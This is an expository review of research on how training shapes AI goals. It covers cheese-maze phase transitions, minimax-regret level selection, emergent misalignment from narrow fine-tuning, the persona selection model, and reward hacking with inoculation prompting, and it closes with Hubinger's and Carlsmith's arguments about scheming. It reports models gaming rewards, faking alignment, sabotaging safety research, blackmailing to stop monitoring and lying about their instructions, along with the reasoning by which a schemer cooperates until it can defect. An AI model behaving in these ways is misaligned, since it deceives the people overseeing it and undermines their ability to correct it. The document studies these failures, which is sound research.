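The idealized learner resembles actual training in that the gradient of Gₙ gives a standard reinforcement learning update. But its link to SGD is still a conjecture, so Elliott and colleagues use the theory only to predict that, under SGD, regret will stay level for long periods and then drop suddenly, and that the learning coefficient will rise at each drop. Researchers had already seen sudden improvements in reinforcement learning, so the predicted rise in the learning coefficient is the more informative test.

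### From "up or left" to "go to the cheese"

Elliott and colleagues tested these predictions in an open room of 11 by 11 squares, where a simulated mouse looks for cheese. The mouse earns 1 for reaching it, multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step after the first, so shorter paths earn more. In a fraction α of episodes the cheese is in a random square, and in the rest it is in the top-left corner. The room has only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. They trained a network with 15 convolutional layers, a common design for processing images, and found that its policy usually matched one of a few types:

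| Phase | What the mouse does | Average estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is | 28 |
| 2a | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner and ignores the cheese | Not given |
| 2b | Does the same, but goes through the cheese if it can on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

The estimates come from 25 networks trained with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, which typically went from phase 1 to phase 2b to phase 3. At each change, regret dropped and the estimated learning coefficient rose quickly, as predicted. The standard deviations were about 6, 47 and 85, so the typical estimates for the three phases are well separated. Late in phase 3, the coefficient gradually fell while the policy stayed almost the same, which Elliott and colleagues interpret as SGD finding simpler ways to represent the policy.

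In CoinRun, running right earned as much in training as seeking the coin, but here the corner policy earned much less than the intended one. By a count of the possible positions, a mouse in phase 2b reaches randomly placed cheese only 29% of the time. With α = 0.6, it therefore gets the cheese in 57.5% of all episodes, compared with 100% in phase 3. Yet in one training run, the agent still wasn't seeking the cheese directly after 2,000 gradient steps, so if the designers had stopped there, they would have had an agent that went to the corner. Agents trained with the cheese always in the corner never learned to seek it elsewhere, and the corner phases didn't appear when the cheese was always in a random square.

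The theory predicted that these changes would go from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, but not which policies would appear. Elliott and colleagues identified the phases by watching many training runs, and measured the learning coefficients in networks that had already reached those phases. They chose α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 for these measurements because those values gave the most runs with two changes. With α at 0.6 or 0.7 and γ at 0.99, the networks went straight from phase 1 to phase 3.

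They also fitted a formula for how many steps the network takes to get from phase 1 to phase 2b:

steps ≈ −180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

This formula fits the runs closely, with errors of at most 9.1%, but its coefficients come from the results, not the theory. One coefficient is hard to reconcile with the theory. Elliott and colleagues reason that a higher α increases the pressure to leave phase 1. If the coefficients stay the same, a larger difference in regret should make the crossover happen earlier. But in the fitted formula, raising α by 0.1 delays the change by about 69 steps.

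We can also use the crossover equation to estimate when an idealized learner would go from phase 2b to phase 3. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the difference in regret is about 0.37 and the difference between the estimated coefficients is about 202, so the crossover should come after about 4,600 episodes. If each step had used only three episodes, the run that was not yet seeking the cheese after 2,000 steps would already have passed this point.

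The mismatch may be partly due to how λ was estimated. Each estimate is the average rise in regret during the same kind of random walk as before, multiplied by a constant, here 1,000. The learning coefficient describes the effect of very small disturbances, but an estimate of 329 means that the walk raised regret by about 0.33 on average, which is large given that no policy's regret can exceed 1.

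Only the phase 3 behavior clearly counts as pursuing a goal, because the mouse steers toward the cheese wherever the cheese is. In phases 1 and 2a, its behavior doesn't depend on the cheese. "Go to the corner" and "move up or left" are also almost the same in a room without inner walls. The experiment may therefore show a goal replacing a movement rule, rather than a more complex goal replacing a simple one. Adding a few walls that force the mouse to move down or right on its way to the corner would help distinguish these two possibilities.

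Elliott and colleagues suggest that the same preference for simplicity could lead more capable agents to acquire resources. Resources are useful in many environments, so a single policy of gathering them might be simpler than a policy with a separate strategy for each environment. The researchers have not compared the learning coefficients of two such policies to test this.

### Choosing levels by regret

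Developers could avoid some of these failures without predicting the agent's goal if they could find the rare levels in which the candidate goals lead to different behavior. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues develop a way to find such levels in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They first prove that ordinary training can fail when these levels are rare. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1 and that 1% of the training levels have the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores at most 0.01 below the best possible average, so if training can stop once the score is that close to the best, it may produce this mouse. The theorem shows that this can happen but not how likely it is, because it doesn't model inductive bias.

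Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy π with the smallest worst-case regret:

minimize over π the maximum over Λ of G(π; Λ)

An adversary chooses Λ, a mixture of levels, to make the agent's regret as large as possible. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can show it only levels with the cheese elsewhere, which raises its regret from 0.01 to as much as 1. A policy that sees the whole level could be optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training brings worst-case regret within 0.01 of that minimum, the agent's regret is at most 0.01 on any mixture of the available levels.

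Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two approaches in three maze games. Agents trained on a fixed mixture of levels learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished the two goals. This was true in the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner and in a version of keys and chests. In the maze where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough, and much longer training helped only slightly. The thresholds differ by a factor of ten between two similar mazes, and nobody had predicted them from a theory of inductive bias.

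The practical versions of minimax regret save the levels where the agent currently does worst and train on them more often. In the corner maze, all of them produced cheese-seeking agents when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. The strongest version also makes small edits to its levels, and the researchers gave it the exact best possible score for each level. It worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

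In practice, the trainer usually has to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own past attempts. This worked badly in keys and chests, where chests were scarce in the levels that mattered. The agent seldom scored well there by chance, so the trainer underestimated how much better it could have done. With this estimate, the version that edits levels did worse than ordinary training. The weaker versions also failed when useful levels were so rare that the adversary hardly ever found one. But even when the original levels always had the cheese in the corner, the method could succeed if the edits could move it.

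These results partly confirm a prediction, since the theorem implied that an ideal version of the method would succeed and the better approximations mostly did. They measure only the agent's behavior on the test levels, so they don't show whether it has an internal representation of the cheese. The method assumes that the trainer can produce the unusual levels and that the reward is correct in them.

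For the warehouse firm, minimax regret could find the grey bay doors without anyone thinking of them, if the simulator could change a door's color. It could not distinguish seeking the bay from a goal that leads to different behavior only after training ends, because both goals would have zero regret on every level the adversary could choose.

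## Fine-tuning experiments on language models

The agents in these mazes and games began with random parameters, but a language model begins fine-tuning with what it learned in pretraining. This includes concepts such as help, approval and reward, and knowledge of many kinds of people who care about them. When several goals would earn the same reward, which one the model learns probably depends on what it already tended to do after pretraining.

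Suppose the warehouse firm puts a pretrained language model in charge of its cart. Before further training, the model plans to go to the loading bay in 30% of episodes and to the yellow door in 10%, and does something useless in the other 60%. In training, the first two plans lead to the same door. Rewards will eliminate the useless plans, but the firm can't predict from the rewards whether or how the ratio between the other two will change.

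### How far fine-tuning moves the model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy answers that someone else supplies. The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot controller on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare those that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the models' scores on unrelated tests, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

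Models forgot more when their answers to the new task moved further from their original ones, as measured by KL divergence. In a small image classifier, this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the parameters had moved accounted for 58% at most. In the language models, it accounted for 71%. For the classifier, the researchers could also calculate which correct labels would require the smallest divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage comes from staying close to the original answers, not from the rewards themselves.

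Reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its original behavior because it can only strengthen answers that the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this with two other methods. Training the model on its own correct answers, without penalizing wrong ones, worked like ordinary reinforcement learning. A method that penalized wrong answers but took all its examples from sources other than the model behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

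They also proved a theorem. Among all the policies that always earn the reward, reinforcement learning converges to the policy π with the smallest divergence from the starting policy π₀:

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

In the warehouse, this policy drops the useless plans and keeps the others in their original proportions, so the cart seeks the bay 75% of the time and yellow 25% of the time. Its divergence is 0.92, compared with 2.30 for a model that learned by copying only yellow-seeking plans, which would also earn full reward.

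The proof assumes rewards of 0 or 1 and a convex set of possible policies, and it treats each round of training as a complete reweighting of the model's answers. Ordinary gradient steps are smaller and give a different result. If each plan has its own adjustable score, under Lambert's formula the bay plan's score at first rises three times as fast as the yellow plan's, because the model tries the bay plan three times as often. By the time 99% of episodes succeed, the model tries the bay plan about 24 times as often. Reinforcement learning can therefore exaggerate the pretrained model's preference even when the reward is the same either way.

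Studies of the models' internals also suggest that fine-tuning leaves most of the pretrained network in place. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison in which fewer than 1% of the identified features were specific to the fine-tuned model. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file, as a pretrained model might. But small pretrained models that other researchers trained on hard chess puzzles seem to have acquired new abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues worked with models of moderate size, and they don't know whether their results hold for the largest ones.

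### Broad misbehavior from narrow training

A small change in what a model does on one task can still have large effects elsewhere. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident in 2025 when they fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the training examples, in which users asked for help with ordinary programming tasks and the assistant always supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. After training on these examples, GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

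Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One contained secure code written for the same requests. The other contained the same insecure code, but the users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset led to broad misbehavior in the original tests, so the insecure code had this effect only when the request gave no legitimate reason for it.

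Misalignment rates vary widely with the training data and the test. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), between 26.8% and 34.5% of answers to questions outside the training topic were misaligned after fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports data. *Position* (2026) reports much lower rates, 5.88% and 4.52% of coherent answers, after training on two sets of unusual but harmless preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted caused some. So malicious examples aren't necessary for emergent misalignment, although they seem to make it stronger.

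A model could fit the insecure code by learning only to write bad code. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Anna Soligo and others, which found that the general solution, behaving badly everywhere, is more stable and easier to learn than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, hoping that one of them would lead to a narrower solution. No schedule produced a model that behaved much better at the same training loss. In most of their other experiments too, misalignment increased as the training loss fell.

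This is the kind of inductive bias that the direct approach requires, since both solutions fit the data and training favors one of them. But researchers measured it only after they had seen the effect. Nobody had predicted from volume or description length that general badness would be simpler for GPT-4o than bad code.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, show that emergent misalignment is partly predictable before fine-tuning. They recorded a model's internal activity on the training examples and on 822 test prompts, then measured how far each prompt's activity was from the average for the training examples. After fine-tuning, the model gave worse answers to prompts that had been closer to that average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and severity of misbehavior averaged −0.73. Before fine-tuning, it was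 only −0.07.

The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method predicts, because Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best result, though many other layers gave similar ones. The distances also failed to predict how the answers would change when the researchers reworded a prompt without changing its meaning. They indicate where misbehavior will appear, but not whether a dataset will cause it or what form it will take. Still, the distances are measured entirely in the model before fine-tuning, so the result is good evidence that the way a pretrained model represents a prompt affects how far it generalizes what it learns in fine-tuning.

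The format of the training data matters for the same reason. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Misalignment fell in every case they tried, by an average of 52.5%.

### A feature for disreputable characters

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect information in one subject at a time. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, for instance, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. To look for the cause inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. They trained it on the pretrained model that underlies GPT-4o because they expected the relevant features to have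 formed before fine-tuning.

One feature became much more active after training on incorrect information than after training on correct information. The pretraining text that activated it most was mostly quotations from morally questionable characters, including a war criminal and the villain of a story, so the researchers called it the "misaligned persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced misalignment almost to nothing in the model trained on insecure code, and by less in one trained on bad legal information.

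These interventions show that the feature helps cause the misbehavior. OpenAI saw the same generalization in reinforcement learning. When a grader rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, the model became broadly misaligned and sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona."

OpenAI also reversed the effect quickly, bringing the insecure-code model's misalignment down to 0% by fine-tuning it on just 120 examples of secure code. We might expect the model to switch back this easily if it had only switched characters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It also found that models recovered almost at once, but traced this largely to a difference in length between the good and bad responses. When the lengths were equal, fine-tuning could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

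Li and colleagues doubt that one internal direction controls misalignment in general. They took a model trained on bad medical advice and removed the direction in its activity that best separated good answers from bad ones. The share of misaligned answers fell from 4.48% to 1.30%. But when they instead took the corresponding direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from the medical model, the share rose to 15.28%. This makes it unlikely that every model has a single direction for bad behavior that any bad dataset will activate. It doesn't refute OpenAI's result, because Li and colleagues used a different model and calculated their directions differently from OpenAI's feature.

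### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic offer a general account of such results. In their view, a pretrained model can imitate many characters, and fine-tuning selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. To predict the effect of a training example, they suggest asking what sort of character would give that response, because training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character.

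A strict version of this idea treats fine-tuning as Bayesian inference about who the Assistant is:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

Suppose a pretrained model assigns 98% probability to a careful Assistant, 1.9% to a careless one and 0.1% to a malicious one, and that these characters would slip a security hole into code 1%, 30% and 60% of the time, respectively. After five examples of insecure code, the probability of the malicious character rises to 63%, and after ten it reaches 98%. A malicious programmer would also give bad medical advice, so the misbehavior spreads to medicine. But if the user asks for insecure code and all three characters would supply it equally often, the examples don't favor any of them. This would explain why the control dataset with legitimate requests had no broad effect in the original tests.

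Marks and colleagues think the strict version is probably too strong, so they defend the looser claim that the Assistant's character is a good guide to the system's behavior. The strict version does seem to predict too much. Under it, ten examples would leave almost no doubt about the character, but models trained on far larger datasets still give good answers to most questions.

The looser claim also covers cases unrelated to malice. Betley and others found that models trained to give archaic names for birds began to answer as though it were the 19th century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38. Another group trained a model on documents stating that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When later told to answer as Pangolin, the model used German, though its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. There is also some evidence about AI characters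 in particular. A 2026 study by Tice and colleagues found that adding more descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse.

In one case, the account bears on which goal a model will name. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a piece of private reasoning for Claude Opus 4 that mentioned a secret goal, and the model completed it by writing that the goal was making paperclips. Its training probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips, but making them is the standard example of a dangerous AI's goal in writing about AI. Because the model was completing a sentence and not pursuing a goal, this is stronger evidence about which goals the character might claim to have than about what the system would do.

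The account also leads to predictions that developers could test. To keep a model's instructions confidential, developers could train it to say either that it doesn't know what they are or that it can't reveal them. Both answers protect the instructions equally well, but Marks and colleagues predict that training the model to give the first will make it more willing to lie about other things, because only a dishonest character would give that answer.

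### Permission to cheat

A model that cheats in training may have learned only to cheat, or it may have taken on a character that also does worse things. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with flaws that allowed reward hacking, which means earning the reward without solving the problem. Models that learned to hack also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers told the models in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, the models still hacked but the broader misbehavior largely did not appear.

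Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would usually fail, and hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also did worse in tests of whether they would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from being installed, or frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models that had received permission to cheat scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. However, a team at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from such permission in the models it tested.

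The persona selection model easily explains why permission matters, because cheating with permission is little evidence of what a character is like. Simplicity of the policy alone doesn't explain it, since the cheating is the same with or without permission, and a sentence in the prompt hardly changes how complicated the cheating is.

The same reasoning suggests that developers could change what cheating implies before reinforcement learning begins. Jose and Stastny tried this by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws that developers could fix. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But when reinforcement learning then taught it to cheat without a permissive prompt, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its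 runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others (higher is worse).

Documents could steer the model in another direction. When Jose and Stastny trained it on about 19,000 documents saying that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences, learning to cheat made the model reason that way more often. They suggest that documents can create a new association but can't easily override a strong one from pretraining, such as the link between cheating and bad character. This is plausible, since pretraining uses thousands of times as much text. But it means that we can't find out what a model infers from its own behavior by asking it, and unless forecasters have some other way to find out, the persona selection model is of little use to them.

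Dubiński and colleagues found that the wording of a prompt may matter more than its meaning. They used a dataset, from the same work as the bird names, in which 90 harmless answers match Hitler's biography. Training on it makes a model identify as Hitler when a request uses a certain format. To prevent this, they trained models with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The models then seldom claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. An instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character also produced many claims to be Hitler, as did some unrelated instructions that shared a few words with the original.

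Other common remedies also left misbehavior that appeared only in certain contexts. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared four defenses, including a penalty for diverging from the safe starting model. They got the best overall results by mixing in ordinary training examples, chosen for how differently an aligned and a misaligned model would predict them. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in harmless data can hide misalignment. After they trained GPT-4o on a dataset of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual test questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when they asked it to format its answers as Python text.

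### Harmless data that brings out a trait

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that harmless data can even be necessary for a model to learn a bad lesson. They told Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to respond only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can pass on traits to a copy of itself through unrelated data like this. When they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. After training on both sets, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

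Adding examples also increases the amount of training, but when Clarke and colleagues trained a copy on the first 5,000 lists for the same number of steps, it still used no German. The same thing happened with the bird names. With 600 archaic names addressed to Michael, at most 10% of the answers to Michael sounded like they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 modern names addressed to other people raised the rate to 72% in one model and 77% in another.

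The explanation is probably similar to the one for the four-cue cart. In the first 5,000 lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so the model could associate German with either. The task affects far more of the model's activity than the name does, so training can fit the data with a smaller change by associating German with number lists. That association has no effect in an ordinary conversation. The other 100,000 lists contain the task without German, so only the name can explain the difference.

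Clarke and colleagues express this as a regression with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The share of the trait that appears in conversations with Michael is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Here n_p is the number of examples that carry the trait, n_c is the number of clean examples, and q is how closely the clean tasks resemble the others, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the pull toward the original model on the task and the name. With *a* = 50, *c* = 1,500 and *q* = 1, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 trait-carrying examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 clean ones. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration, so the close match with 0% and 72% isn't a test of the formula. But the formula explains why clean data on unrelated tasks had no effect here, and why, in a training set of fixed size, the trait was strongest at an intermediate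 mixture.

The formula omits the optimizer, but the choice of optimizer made a large difference. In similar experiments with another small model, Gemma, the trait appeared when Clarke and colleagues used a version of Adam but not when they used plain SGD. In the bird-name experiment, SGD did transmit the 19th-century persona in Qwen3-8B, but the persona was no longer specific to Michael. So the optimizer can change what a real language model learns from the same data, just as it changed the destination of the cart.

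In keeping with the direct approach, this explanation refers only to which cues occur together and how much the model must change to use each one, not to characters. But Clarke and colleagues also point out that it closely matches the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, in which a strong cue prevents a weaker one from gaining strength, and presenting the strong cue without the reward lets the weaker one gain strength. This conditioning model seems to describe fine-tuning quite well, whatever the faults of the popular idea that training by reward produces a desire for reward.

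The effect could also cause safety checks to miss harmful training data. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of reward hacking with a prompt that permitted it. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, not much more than the 4.3% before training. When a fifth of the examples involved reward hacking and the rest were the model's own normal answers under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%. A developer who tested the reward-hacking examples alone would have seen little reason to remove them.

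### Whether simplicity corrects flawed feedback

Some researchers hope that inductive bias will lead models to learn the rules people meant to teach, despite mistakes in human feedback. A rule such as "be honest" may be simpler for a pretrained model than "be honest except where the raters make mistakes," so a model with a bias toward simplicity might learn the first rule. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) discusses this conjecture and cites some support from earlier experiments, in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels corrected some of the mistakes in those labels. Harris and colleagues expect such correction to fail when the mistakes also follow a simple pattern, as when raters reward a model for agreeing with them.

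In one of the experiments, a language model judged whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct. If the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing with the user. The value of *s*, which represents how easily flattery sways the evaluator, varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If all values in that range were equally likely, the average reward for agreeing with a wrong answer was 1, the same as for correcting it. If the answer was right, an honest model and a flattering one would both agree and receive the same reward. Apart from a bonus for varied output, the reward therefore favored neither policy, so any bias toward honesty in training should have shown in this experiment.

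Training barely changed how often the model accepted wrong answers, as Shenfeld and colleagues' results would lead us to expect. Its false-positive rate was 47.4% before training and averaged 47.9% afterwards.

Harris and colleagues then labeled each problem with the evaluator's suggestibility. This breaks the tie, because a model that reads the label can earn more reward by being honest with strict evaluators and agreeing with suggestible ones. They tested the trained models with a label for an evaluator who is never swayed by flattery, and so is stricter than any in training. The average false-positive rate fell to 21.6%, although three of the nine runs didn't improve.

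Their other experiment used political articles, some slanted left and some right. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the model's even-handedness from 82.0% to 49.8%, even though a balanced article might seem a simple compromise between the two slants. Labels that described each article's slant raised it to 64.8% when the researchers asked for an unbiased article. Neither experiment measured how simple the competing rules were for the model. The results show that we can't count on simplicity to correct errors like these, but they don't show that the models had no simplicity bias.

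### Inductive bias or psychology?

The persona selection model replaces questions about volume and complexity with questions about people, so it could be the kind of analogy that the direct approach was meant to avoid. It does better than the analogy with evolution on Quintin Pope's test, which is whether the same cause is at work in both cases. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text by and about people, so there is a clear reason why its behavior should resemble theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI have also found some of the corresponding features inside the models, while no comparable evidence connects a network to the ancestral environment.

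The account also depends on a claim about gradient descent. Marks and colleagues argue that deep learning probably has an inductive bias toward reusing existing mechanisms, and that simulating a character is an easy way to fit conversations between users and an assistant. They compare this reuse to the way evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes. The analogy is weak evidence about gradient descent, but the small divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues measured and the features that survive fine-tuning give the claim better support. The Bayesian version has the same form as the volume hypothesis, but it uses the probability of each character in the pretrained model instead of the probability of each function in a random network.

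Nobody has calculated the probability of a malicious Assistant from a learning coefficient or a measure of volume. Forecasters instead use what they know about people, which makes it easy to fit the account to the results afterwards. Insecure code, for example, might indicate a malicious, careless or sarcastic character. Li and colleagues found that misbehavior consistently declined with distance from the training data in models fine-tuned on insecure code, but not in models instructed to be evil or shown examples of evil answers. A defender could reply that fine-tuning produces a character who is bad only in certain situations, and Dubiński and colleagues write of "conditional personas." But we could not have predicted from knowledge of people that a character would turn malicious when asked for Python text.

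Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure whether the Assistant's character accounts for everything the system does. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch among characters until it found one that held the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters wanted it. They also report an experiment in which the user's turn announces a coin flip that will decide the Assistant's next task, and the model continues the user's text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the coin had landed on the side assigned to a harmless task 88% of the time, and on the side assigned to a harmful one 1% of the time. The pretrained model gave the two sides about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had evidently affected what the model wrote in the user's turn.

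They expect that much more reinforcement learning could weaken the account, since agents that learn chess or Go from scratch become highly capable without imitating anyone. They had not noticed the account weakening during 2025, when developers greatly increased such training, but they are unsure whether it will.

For the warehouse, the persona selection model clearly predicts the goal of delivering parcels to the loading bay. A character who takes parcels there on request is someone who wants to deliver them there, and hardly anyone in the pretraining text cares strongly about yellow doors. The other methods gave no clear prediction, since volume favored yellow by only 55% to 45% and the answer from the margin theorems depended on the optimizer. Whether a model will want to help users or win their approval is harder to predict, because the pretraining text is full of people who want to help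 and people who want to be liked, and most of them want both.

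## Attempts to deduce whether future systems will scheme

Tests that distinguish between two goals are less useful for detecting scheming, which means behaving well in training to gain power later for other ends. A competent schemer would recognize many of the tests and pass them. Several researchers have therefore tried to use the inductive biases of training to deduce how likely it is to produce a schemer.

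### Three ways to follow the Bible

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) considers an AI whose training is so varied and difficult that it can't do well without understanding exactly what its developers want. Such an AI could have different reasons for doing well, which Hubinger compares to three people's reasons for following the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants the same things as God. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, so he studies it closely. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he follows the Bible to stay out of hell. Similarly, an AI could have its developers' goal built in, or aim to find out what they want and do it, or want something else in the long run and cooperate only until it can safely stop. All three AIs would earn full reward, and the third is a schemer.

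The goals a model ends up with may depend on the route training takes. Researchers have fine-tuned copies of one language model on the same data and found that some generalized quite differently from others, which suggests that accidents during training can have lasting effects. Grokking suggests the opposite, because a network can spend a long time on useless solutions and still find the exact one. Hubinger leaned slightly toward thinking that the route matters little, but argued that a schemer is the most likely result either way.

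Hubinger first considers the case where the route matters. Early in training, a model learns rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as going right instead of getting the coin. To produce a model like Jesus, gradient descent would have to perfect these substitutes before the model learned how its own training works. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely, because each correction to the goal improves performance less than the last, while learning more about the world continues to help. The model would then know things about what its developers want that its goals don't reflect, and gradient descent could improve its performance by connecting that knowledge to its actions.

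One way to make the connection is to give the model Luther's goal of doing whatever the developers want. But "what the developers want" has many slightly wrong versions, such as whatever a certain person says, and each version lowers the model's reward until training corrects it. Ducklings similarly follow the first thing they see, which is usually but not always their mother. The other way is to extend the model's existing goals into the distant future. A model that wants gold coins forever, and understands its training, can work out that it should cooperate for now. This change immediately gives the best performance the model's knowledge allows. After that, the reward no longer depends on which long-term goal the model has, so training puts little pressure on the model to change it.

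The argument depends on the extension being a small change to the network, and nobody has measured its size. Carlsmith (2023) also points out in *Scheming AIs* that before the model could scheme, it had to earn its reward honestly. Its goals are therefore probably already close to some goal that earns full reward without scheming, and adjusting them slightly might be easier than adding a long-term plan.

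For the case where the path training takes doesn't matter, Hubinger compares the finished models by simplicity and speed. He treats each model as a description of the world, a planner and a goal. All the candidates need roughly the same description and planner, so they differ mainly in the length of the goal. Jesus's goal has to spell out everything the developers want, and Luther's has to specify correctly where to find out what they want. Pascal's can be any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, so its advantage in simplicity grows as the developers' wishes get more complicated.

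A preference for speed counts against the Pascal model, which has to keep working out that cooperating serves its own goals. Hubinger doubts that developers could make much use of this, because a strong preference for speed would probably make models worse. When researchers trained translation models of various sizes, the ones just large enough to fit their training data did worst on new text. But size is only a rough proxy for speed. Developers might be able to discourage long chains of reasoning without using a smaller model, and this experiment doesn't show how that would affect performance.

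Hubinger measures the resulting problem in bits. If each extra bit of description halves a model's probability, an advantage of 10 bits makes schemers about 1,000 times as likely as the alternative, and an advantage of 10,000 bits makes them about 10³⁰¹⁰ times as likely. Developers might overcome a 10-bit advantage with modest changes to training, but a 10,000-bit advantage could require an entirely different method. Hubinger doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth.

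### Counting goals

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has gone through standard training on long real-world tasks. A schemer in Carlsmith's sense has a goal that extends beyond the episode, the period over which training pushes the model to earn reward.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. To earn full reward without scheming, it must want gold coins during the episode, or something that almost always goes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, and any of these goals would give it a reason to collect coins for now. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore earn full reward, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this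 the strict counting argument.

Carlsmith accepts that there are more schemers in this sense but doubts that their number makes a schemer likely. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone who prefers Mexican food will probably still eat at a Mexican restaurant. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, 100 training steps that each halved the possibilities would make up the difference, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. But those steps have to favor the non-schemer. A million steps that reward both equally would leave the ratio unchanged, just as a million episodes with a yellow bay door did nothing to separate the cart's two goals.

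Carlsmith finds the hazy version of the counting argument more convincing. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn full reward, so without a good reason to expect otherwise, we should take the possibility seriously. The number of suitable goals still matters. Carlsmith would not take seriously the idea that a model cooperates to get the laboratory's staff a raise, because only one odd goal leads to that. Carlsmith admits that the hazy argument is unprincipled. Both arguments also assume that scheming would serve the model's goals, but it might not if training kept changing those goals while the model cooperated.

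### How much a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith also estimates how much simpler a schemer's goal could be. If a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes no more than about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. A schemer would save less than that, because it has to understand honesty to fake it. The saving comes only from directing the model's efforts at one concept it already has instead of another.

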